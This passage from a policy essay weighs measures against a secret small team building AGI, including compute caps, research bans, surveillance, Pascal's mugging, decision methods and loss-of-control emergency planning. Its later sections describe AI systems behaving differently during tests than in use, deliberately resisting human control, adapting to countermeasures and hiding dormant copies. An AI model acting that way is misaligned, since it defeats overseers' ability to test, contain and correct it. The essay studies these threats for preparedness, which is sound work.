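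Caps this tight would delay useful AI as well as dangerous AI, though Barnett thinks the delay is probably worth accepting. Researchers could still make about half of the improvements he studied. He also raises the more awkward possibility that a shortage of compute could push researchers towards methods that need less of it. The caps would then encourage people to look for the very methods that could let a small team build AGI.

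In 2025, the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett works, proposed going much further in a draft international agreement. Countries led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require developers to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ in advance. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility.

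This is one of the few proposals with thresholds low enough to matter for the basement scenario, though only barely. A team with ten H100s would be below the hardware limit. It would have to report a run of 2 × 10²² FLOP, but not the two-week run of about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP that Byrnes's other estimate implies. The agreement would also halt most work at the frontier, so governments would sign it only if they believed the large developers posed a very serious danger.

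### Limits on research

The draft agreement would also prohibit some research, because better methods would make any compute limit less effective over time. The ban would cover work that brings superintelligence closer, including more efficient training methods, and governments would check compliance partly by talking to researchers. It could in principle apply to someone who owns no unusual hardware.

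The main difficulty is knowing what to ban. In Byrnes's account, the decisive research looks like a series of toy models with no practical use until it is almost finished. Officials would have to recognise its importance before most experts did. A ban broad enough to be sure of covering it would also cover a lot of neuroscience, statistics and robotics.

Byrnes calls regulating people who play with toy models and publish the results "a hell of an ask", and considers it so unlikely to happen that discussing it is a waste of time. He also expects these researchers to have friends in the safety movement. Nearly all the people he considers to be doing the most dangerous work already describe it as work on robustness, controllability or interpretability, and he thinks most of them believe that description. When campaigners attack language models, these researchers can truthfully say that they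 don't like them either.

The American export controls on cryptography, which Byrnes mentions, are a partial precedent. Until the late 1990s, the US government treated strong encryption software much like a weapon. People needed a licence to send it abroad, and officials counted posting its source code online as an export. Several people sued, arguing that code is a form of speech.

The courts disagreed. In *Karn v. Department of State* (1996), a federal judge rejected an engineer's challenge to a rule that let him export a printed book of encryption code but not a disk containing the same code. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), brought by a mathematician who had written an encryption program as a graduate student, an appeals court ruled two to one that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The court withdrew that decision so a larger group of judges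 could hear the case. Before they did, the government relaxed its rules, and the case ended in 2003 without a final ruling on the question.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. But it also said that national security can sometimes outweigh the right to speak, and it sent the case back to the lower court because the rules had changed. The Supreme Court never decided the issue. A law against publishing AI methods would therefore face a serious challenge in the United States, but these cases don't show that it would fail.

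The precedent also concerns people who wanted to publish. A ban on publication would not restrict a team that plans to tell nobody, though it could make the team's work harder by leaving it less public research to build on. The ban would also keep safety researchers from studying the method and make it harder for anyone to notice that a dangerous idea was nearly complete.

### If almost anyone could build AGI

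Byrnes expects that once somebody develops and publishes the right method, tens of thousands of people and organisations around the world will be able to train a superintelligence from scratch. The problem would then extend beyond one secret team. In *AGI in a vulnerable world*, Bergal (2020) considers a similar situation, in which a very large number of people can build unsafe AGI before anyone can build safe AGI.

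She thinks this is more likely if safe AGI is much harder to build than unsafe AGI, if progress depends more on software than on compute, and if organisations can't keep their software secret for long. She thinks it is also more likely if individuals' computing power grows quickly and if unsafe AGI needs only a simple extension of existing methods. In 2020, she saw large organisations making most of the progress, while smaller teams reproduced their results soon afterwards with far fewer resources. She also describes a variant in which someone builds safe AGI first, but it can't protect people against the unsafe systems that follow.

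The evidence since then supports part of this. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, but training a frontier model takes far more compute than it did in 2020. In her scenario, a small team only has to catch up while there is still no defence, which makes it more plausible than the basement scenario. She suggests investing seriously in information security and secrecy, though she notes that becoming less open may make it harder for companies to recruit talented people.

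In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what a society could do about such a technology. He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. As an example, he imagines that nuclear bombs had been easy to make from common materials such as glass and metal. Among billions of people, a few would be willing to use one, and catching them afterwards would not save the cities they bombed.

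Bostrom considers several ways out, including restricting the technology and making fewer people want to misuse it. If those fail, he thinks society would need extremely effective preventive policing and a way for countries to act together. He illustrates the policing with a "high-tech panopticon", in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious behaviour, and officials check whatever it flags. He doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true or recommend building such a system now, and he acknowledges that a government could use it to make a tyranny permanent.

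AGI would fit his example only if it were easy to build and a single bad system could cause a catastrophe that others couldn't stop. Byrnes believes both are true. Even then, general surveillance might work less well against AGI than against bombs. Building a bomb requires handling particular materials, but someone working on a new learning algorithm just types code, as millions of other people do. The watchers would have to understand the code well enough to tell who was close to success, and anyone who can do that may be close to building an AGI too.

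A government would also be permanently recording the private lives of its whole population to prevent something it may never be able to show would have happened. That is very hard to justify for something as unlikely as the basement scenario. The case for some kind of preventive control would be stronger if methods became so cheap that thousands of groups could catch up with a dangerous system, because that danger would not depend on anyone making a secret discovery.

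Byrnes sees one other way to gain time. A single group with a long lead could keep the algorithm secret and use the lead for testing, though he thinks this might add months at best. He also rejects a ban on closed-source AI, partly because nobody could enforce it against a small group with a few chips and partly because sharing the method would speed everyone up.

### What rules for large developers still achieve

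The existing laws can still be useful despite this. If a small secret team has about a 2% chance of being first, most of the remaining risk comes from companies large enough for these laws to cover. A law that made AGI projects at those companies a tenth less dangerous would do more good than ending all small secret projects, unless the small projects were at least five times as dangerous. Byrnes might say that they are, since he expects little warning and little time for testing. He still thinks it is probably better for governments to know where the giant data centres are and what they are running, though he calls this "only marginally helpful".

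Rules for large developers can also affect small teams indirectly. California and New York require large frontier developers to describe how they protect unreleased models from theft. Stealing such a model would help a small team far more than a few extra processors would, so better security removes one shortcut to AGI.

But rules that slow the large developers also give someone else more time to be first. In the simple race described earlier, two and a half extra years raised the small team's chance of being first by less than one percentage point. That increase is small compared with what safety research might achieve in the extra time, if people use it.

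## Whether an unpredictable breakthrough can guide policy

Legislators know who the large developers are and roughly what they are building. Nobody can tell them which secret team might build AGI, when it might succeed, or what its work would look like shortly beforehand. Some people conclude from this that the possibility shouldn't influence policy at all, while others conclude that preparation has to start now.

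### The case against acting

An official who asked for money to stop a secret AGI project would have trouble saying what to spend it on, because there is no known site to inspect and no date to work towards. Nobody could check later whether the money had helped, either, because ten years without a secret AGI would look the same whether the spending had prevented one or no such team had ever existed.

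Staff and political attention are limited too, and more likely dangers need them. In *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, Curi (2026) reports that AI executives are planning for a catastrophic event, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet or even power and water. Many people in the industry told her they expect a major event within six to twelve months. A government with only a few AI specialists could reasonably assign them all to prepare for such an event.

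Measures that would reach a secret team would also certainly do harm. Monitoring researchers or restricting ordinary hardware would reduce people's privacy, cost them money and hold back useful research every day. The measures would help only if a secret team existed, would otherwise have succeeded and caused a disaster, and the measures stopped it.

### A tiny chance of an enormous loss

The usual reply is that the loss would be so large that even a small chance of preventing it is worth a high price. Yudkowsky named the trouble with this kind of reasoning "Pascal's mugging" in 2007, and Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal’s mugging*, turned it into a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal to hand over his wallet anyway, and promises to repay him by magic with extra days of happy life. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal. He puts the chance that the mugger has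 such powers and will keep his word at one in 10 quadrillion, so the mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion days. Pascal's expected gain in happy days is

(1,000 quadrillion ÷ 10 quadrillion) − 1 = 99

Pascal can find no mistake in the calculation and gives up his wallet. If he had been more doubtful, the mugger could have promised more. Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* moves the scene to a present-day pub, where the mugger wants a pint and argues from plausible facts about humanity's long-term future instead of magic.

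A campaigner who argued that AGI from a secret team could kill everyone, so any reduction in the risk justifies any sacrifice, would be repeating the mugger's argument. But a 2% chance is 200 trillion times the probability that Pascal gives the mugger's promise. If a small team's AGI would certainly be disastrous, even a measure that prevented one in a thousand such disasters could have a 1-in-50,000 chance of preventing one. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares work on risks like these to voting, which people consider reasonable although a single vote rarely decides an election.

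However, the 2% is a product of guesses. Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, continues Bostrom's story with a friend who advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his estimates of expected value. That is good advice here, because when an argument relies mostly on the size of the loss, a small mistake in the probability can cause an enormous mistake in the answer.

Drastic measures can also do enormous harm. Universal surveillance might make a tyranny permanent, and anyone who counts a small chance of extinction as a reason for surveillance has to count a small chance of permanent tyranny as a reason against it. If a large developer's AGI could also kill everyone, the potential loss is the same for both dangers, so a government deciding which to spend money on has to compare probabilities and costs, as it would for any other risk.

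### Why waiting for a sign may fail

In *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky argues against putting off safety work until AGI is visibly close. He begins with a 1968 experiment in which Latané and Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those who sat with two actors pretending not to care responded only 10% of the time. Five of eight groups of three real students did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough.

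Yudkowsky argues that each student was afraid of looking foolish and took the others' calm as a sign that nothing was wrong. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but when it sounds, everyone knows they can leave without embarrassment. He predicts that AGI will have no such alarm, and that every sign of it will be open to argument until somebody has a working system.

He also thinks that even experts are bad at recognising such signs. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, three years before he ran one. People further from the work do worse, because the timing of a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed group knows, while everyone else judges by what they know themselves.

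Most of a panel of AI experts at a conference agreed that AGI was very far off. Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers. He also cites a survey of AI researchers whose combined forecast gave machines an even chance of being able to do every occupation within 121 years. Other researchers in the survey, who were asked about every task instead, gave a combined forecast of 44 years. One reader attributed some of this gap to the order of the questions, because the first group had just estimated dates for a series of easier jobs and may have felt obliged to give a later date for all occupations.

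Another reader compared the wait for AGI to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected wait is 20 rolls at the start, and it is still 20 just before the roll that succeeds. Suppose the die is rolled once a year and preparations take ten years. If preparations start now, there is a 60% chance that they will be finished in time. If they start in five years, the chance is 46%, and no one will have had any sign during those five years that it was time to begin.

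The argument in Yudkowsky's essay has weaknesses as a general rule. A researcher pointed out in the comments that seeing no evidence of a secret breakthrough is still weak evidence that there isn't one. Another commenter noted that people obey fire alarms because they have practised since childhood, so they might also learn to respond to an AI milestone agreed on beforehand. Legislators can also act on disputed signs. People disagree about whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI, much as Yudkowsky predicted, but three American states passed laws on frontier AI without waiting for agreement. However, those legislators were responding to companies that advertise their progress, which a secret team would not do.

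Byrnes reaches a similar conclusion because he believes a new paradigm could go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent within two years. If making such a system safe takes longer than that, people have to do most of the safety work while the system still has little ability, or before it exists. He wants them to work out test procedures in advance and make progress on alignment, which means getting an AI to pursue the goals its developers intend. He expects the system to resemble a brain, and people can already study brains, so they have somewhere to start.

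He doubts that the new AI could help much with its own safety, because by the time it was good enough at research to contribute, inventing superintelligence would be the easier task. He also thinks that news of the method would set off a rush to copy it, while secrecy would keep outsiders from evaluating the danger or working on the problem. Testing would be less reliable than it is for today's models, because a system that never stops learning might later work out what it failed to understand during the test.

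This makes a good case for starting early if the warning really would be so short, but it doesn't show that early work will succeed. Researchers would have to guess what kind of system they are preparing for, and learning enough about the brain's algorithm to make it safe might help somebody build it.

### How unpredictable breakthroughs are

Both sides assume that nobody could see the breakthrough coming. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) asked how one could tell that AGI was one very large project away, as the atomic bomb was in 1942. They use a problem's "surface area", or how easily people can divide it into parts and work on them at the same time. In 1932, no amount of money would have bought a bomb within three years, because nobody knew what the parts were. By 1942, physicists knew that the parts included separating isotopes and shaping explosives, and the American government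 could pay thousands of people to work on them.

Levin and Maas suggest watching for six signs that AI has reached this stage:

- The field has a list of sub-problems that would add up to AGI.
- Researchers can say how much performance improves with more data, computing or training time.
- Progress depends more on equipment than on rare insights.
- Several approaches to each obstacle can go ahead side by side.
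- Experiments give results quickly.
- Well-informed companies and governments change their behaviour, for instance by suddenly seeking much more money.

In 2020, the last of these signs suggested that AGI was not yet within reach. No AI laboratory had even billions of dollars in yearly funding, although several technology companies could have afforded to provide it. Levin and Maas thought that an all-out effort might cost about $80 billion a year, the same share of the American economy as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme at their peaks, and that only a few governments could pay for one. They were wrong about who would pay, since Alphabet plans to spend more than twice that in 2026, though much of it is for serving customers. The sign still worked rather well as a warning, because anyone who followed the industry's budgets after 2020 could see that its leaders had come to believe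 they knew how to turn money into more capable AI.

Breakthroughs by large projects are therefore less mysterious than Yudkowsky's essay suggests. The basement scenario is closer to another possibility that Levin and Maas describe, in which a single discovery in mathematics, neuroscience or computer science suddenly makes AGI possible with existing technology. They say that nobody could rule out such a discovery in advance or see it coming, but that it would be surprising because the most comparable achievements all took large-scale engineering. However, they list only large projects (the atomic bomb, the moon landings, the Human Genome Project and two giant physics experiments), so the list can't show that large projects are necessary. Including public-key cryptography, which GCHQ's mathematicians discovered with almost no equipment, would have weakened their argument.

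Fermi's case suggests that whether a breakthrough is predictable depends on who is predicting it. A chain reaction seemed impossible to him in 1939, but three months before it happened in 1942, he knew how to do it. Most of the world learned about atomic weapons in 1945. If a small team is on the way to AGI, its members may also know months or years ahead. A government's best hope of a warning is therefore that one of them talks or that the team has to look for a bigger computer.

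### Choosing without a reliable probability

Governments usually rank dangers by likelihood and harm and prepare for those at the top. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, argue that this fails for advanced AI because experts' forecasts differ so much. Britain's national risk assessment, for example, leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those with less than a 1-in-100,000 chance per year. A danger with a 2% chance of occurring over a century would easily meet the likelihood threshold, but nobody can say that it will arrive within two years.

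They recommend robust decision-making, a method from the early 2000s in which planners look for measures that do acceptably well in many possible futures, rather than the best measure for the most likely one. Mengesha and colleagues compiled AI crisis scenarios in four groups: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks, and AI-assisted cyberattacks. Within each group they varied three features, such as whether few or many actors have the dangerous capability. They then asked which powers and skills a government would need in each crisis, whether it could improvise them, and how much harm using them would do.

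The answers come from a small trial that rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, so the details may be unreliable. Getting institutions to act quickly and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under almost every rule for choosing. The exception was a rule that counted only measures able to stop a crisis by themselves. Under that rule, getting institutions to act quickly qualified in just 4% of the crises, while the ability to contain AI systems already in use ranked first, at 32%. The measures that would decide the outcome are useful in fewer crises than coordination, which helps a little in nearly all of them.

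The standard criticism of robust decision-making is that it implicitly assigns the probabilities that planners lack. If a planner gives every scenario equal weight, whoever wrote the list of scenarios determines the result. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge this and give an American example in which terrorism accounted for 12 of 15 national planning scenarios, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities towards terrorism. Similarly, if half of the scenarios were about secret teams, measures against secret teams would look robust.

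Precautionary policy starts from the worst outcome. Under the usual form of the principle, governments shouldn't wait for proof before they act against serious or irreversible harm. Critics reply that this forbids too much, because almost every action, including the precaution itself, could conceivably lead to disaster. Strict limits on AI research might prevent a catastrophe, or they might delay a vaccine that would have stopped one. Weighing such risks requires an estimate of how likely each disaster is, which nobody has. But a planner who ignores likelihood would have to act on any threat, however improbable, if the claimed harm were large enough, a problem known as Pascal's mugging.

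Mengesha and colleagues include a more modest version that works like insurance, in which a government buys protection needed only in the very worst cases. In their trial, this produced a short list of measures, all concerning the ability to contain computing hardware, models, deployed systems and infrastructure. Such a limited purchase is easier to defend than a general rule against risk, though someone still has to decide how much to spend on it.

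### Three measures of equal cost

An invented example shows how much a government needs to know about the small-team case before it can choose. Suppose it can afford one of three measures, and call the probability that a small team builds the first AGI p. Measure A cuts the risk of disaster by 4%, but only if a large developer builds AGI. Measure B cuts it by 3% whoever builds it. Measure C cuts it by 6%, but only if a small team does. If AGI is equally dangerous in either case, the expected cuts in percent are

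A = 4(1 − p), B = 3, C = 6p

Measures A and B are equally good when p is 25%, and B and C are equally good when p is 50%. A is therefore best below 25%, B between 25% and 50%, and C above 50%.

| Chance that a small team is first (p) | Measure A | Measure B | Measure C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.92% | 3% | 0.12% |
| 10% | 3.6% | 3% | 0.6% |
| 25% | 3% | 3% | 1.5% |
| 40% | 2.4% | 3% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 2% | 3% | 3% |
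| 75% | 1% | 3% | 4.5% |

The government doesn't need an exact value of p, only the range it falls in. If its best estimate is 2% and the true value is 20%, measure A is still the right choice. People who disagree about whether p is 1% or 10% don't need to settle the question, because the choice is the same either way.

The answer depends more on how dangerous each kind of AGI is. With p at 2%, measure B overtakes A only if a small team's AGI is more than about 16 times as likely to end in disaster as a large developer's. Because a probability cannot exceed 100%, this requires the large developer's AGI to have at most a 6% chance of disaster. Someone who thinks AGI is very dangerous whoever builds it therefore has less reason to concentrate on small teams.

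At p = 2%, even a perfect version of measure C would cut the total risk by less than measure B does, so C would be worth adopting only if it cost very little.

But a government can usually fund more than one measure, and it tends to adopt the best ones first. Once it has the most useful rules for large developers, the next rule may cut the risk by 3% instead of 4% if a large developer builds AGI first. At p = 2%, that rule cuts the overall risk by 2.94%, slightly less than measure B. A sensible government would then spend some of its money on measures that help no matter who builds AGI, even if it thinks a small team is unlikely to be first.

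Under robust decision-making, the best choice depends on which values of p the planner considers. If the planner considers every value from 0 to 100%, they should choose B, because A and C can each turn out to be useless. But A is the best choice throughout the range from 0.4% to 10%, which is within a factor of five of the 2% estimate, so a planner who considers only that range should choose A. The method doesn't determine which range is reasonable, so the planner still needs the estimate to rule out the extremes.

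### Which real measures are which

Most existing policy resembles measure A. Compute thresholds, audits of companies with large revenues and inspections of giant data centres would help a lot if a large developer builds AGI, but hardly at all if a small team does. Registers that cover small numbers of chips, bans on particular kinds of research and general surveillance are closer to measure C, though they would also affect many other people. Given the numbers above, these measures would be hard to justify even if they did no harm.

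Some measures could help in either case, although few of them help equally.

*Alignment research on other kinds of AI* prepares for a new paradigm, whoever uses it. It would help if a small team built a brain-like system or a large developer switched methods, but much less if language models become AGI. The builders would also have to know about the research and use it. A secret team can easily do this by reading published papers, provided that researchers publish in time.

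*Stronger computer security* makes it harder for a small team to steal a model or a method, and harder for any AI to break into other people's systems. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends protecting developers' algorithms as well as their models' parameters. Byrnes is sceptical about how much such defences can achieve. He borrows the term "free energy" for untaken opportunities that an AI could use to gain power, such as badly protected chips or easily manipulated people. Better security removes some of these, but he expects a superintelligence to find enormous numbers that weaker minds had missed. If he is right, security would help far less against his scenario than against a system only slightly more capable than today's.

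*Protection for whistleblowers* makes an insider's knowledge more likely to reach someone who can act on it. Somani and colleagues want governments to give employees of AI developers a way to report dangers, and to protect those who use it. This could help with a start-up of thirty people or a hidden group inside a large company. It would be more useful for small teams if it covered anyone working on AI at an employer of any size, but it can't help with a researcher who works alone.

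Emergency planning doesn't require knowing in advance who will build AGI. More new work has also appeared on it in the past two years than on most of these subjects.

### Planning for loss of control

Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) argued in *AI Emergency Preparedness* that the US government should prepare for AI emergencies as it does for terrorism, cyberattacks and pandemics, where experts plan without knowing the nature or timing of the next event. One of their three scenarios was loss of human control over an AI.

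Somani and colleagues, writing for the research organisation RAND in July 2025, found gaps at every stage of responding to a loss of control over an AI system. Governments and developers had no shared way to recognise loss of control, and they relied mostly on developers' own tests, which a model might pass by behaving differently during testing than in use. They also had no clear threshold for treating an incident as an emergency. Containment might come too late if a system had already gained control of significant resources.

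Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) later reported, in *Infinite Potential*, on four runs of an exercise called "Robot Insurgency", in which participants played the most senior US national security committee and had to recommend a response to a crisis. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) offered policymakers tools they could use immediately. In China, Xi Jinping had called in April 2025 for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) suggests that Chinese officials could build these systems on frontier developers' safety policies, under which developers test models for dangerous abilities and set out in advance what to do at each level of ability.

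In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) calls for different responses to accidents, such as many AI systems interacting too fast for people to intervene, and to cases where an AI deliberately works against human control. For accidents, he recommends automatic circuit-breakers like those that halt trading when a stock market falls too quickly. Governments could install these now with fairly little political difficulty. A hostile AI would adapt, so he recommends a planned series of increasingly strong steps, from closer monitoring and isolating particular systems to shutting down networks, data centres and finally power supplies.

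The last of these steps could themselves be catastrophic, because hospitals, food supplies and much else depend on electricity and communications. Gruetzemacher therefore wants countries to prepare essential services to survive a shutdown, which would also make leaders more willing to order one. Even after the AI's activity had stopped, people would have to find and remove any dormant copies it had left on other machines before restoring normal service.

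How much of this would work against a small team's AI depends on when people notice it. While the system runs on ten processors in an unknown building, closing large data centres wouldn't stop it. Once it spreads to rented computers, cloud companies could cut it off if they knew which customers to look for. Gruetzemacher leaves detection out of his plan and argues that the response should still work when detection is poor. His argument is more convincing for a system already causing visible damage than for one that stays hidden. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* predicts that loss of control will develop gradually, which would give planners time. Byrnes expects it to happen suddenly, which might leave time for only the first steps of a response plan.

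Having a written plan is also far from being ready. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses national preparedness partly by whether emergency plans cover AI, whether agencies have agreed how to work together, and whether they have held an exercise involving AI since 2024. Mengesha and colleagues judged that a competent government could improvise only one of the 13 capabilities they rated. Some loss-of-control crises needed 12 of the 13 at once, so a single gap could make the rest useless. Their first recommendations, which would cost little, are that governments decide now which institution would lead in each kind of crisis and check that it already has working contacts with AI companies and foreign governments.

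Pandemic planning shows the value and the danger of preparing for an event whose timing nobody can predict. An influenza pandemic was at the top of Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, so the country prepared for one. But its plans didn't account for people spreading a disease without symptoms, as they did with COVID-19, and Mengesha and colleagues conclude that this made the response ineffective. An official review later recommended preparing for a wider range of scenarios. The UK government's *Resilience Action Plan* accepts that nobody can prepare for every risk but says the country can close many of the gaps.

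The comparison with pandemics is limited because they recur and planners can learn from each one, while the first AGI will arrive only once. It is still a reason not to plan in detail for a lone genius with a brain-like program and ten processors. Such a plan could fit the event as poorly as the influenza plan did if the surprise turned out to be a start-up with a thousand chips or a stolen language model. Hospitals that can keep working through a long network failure would be useful in all three cases and in an ordinary cyberattack.
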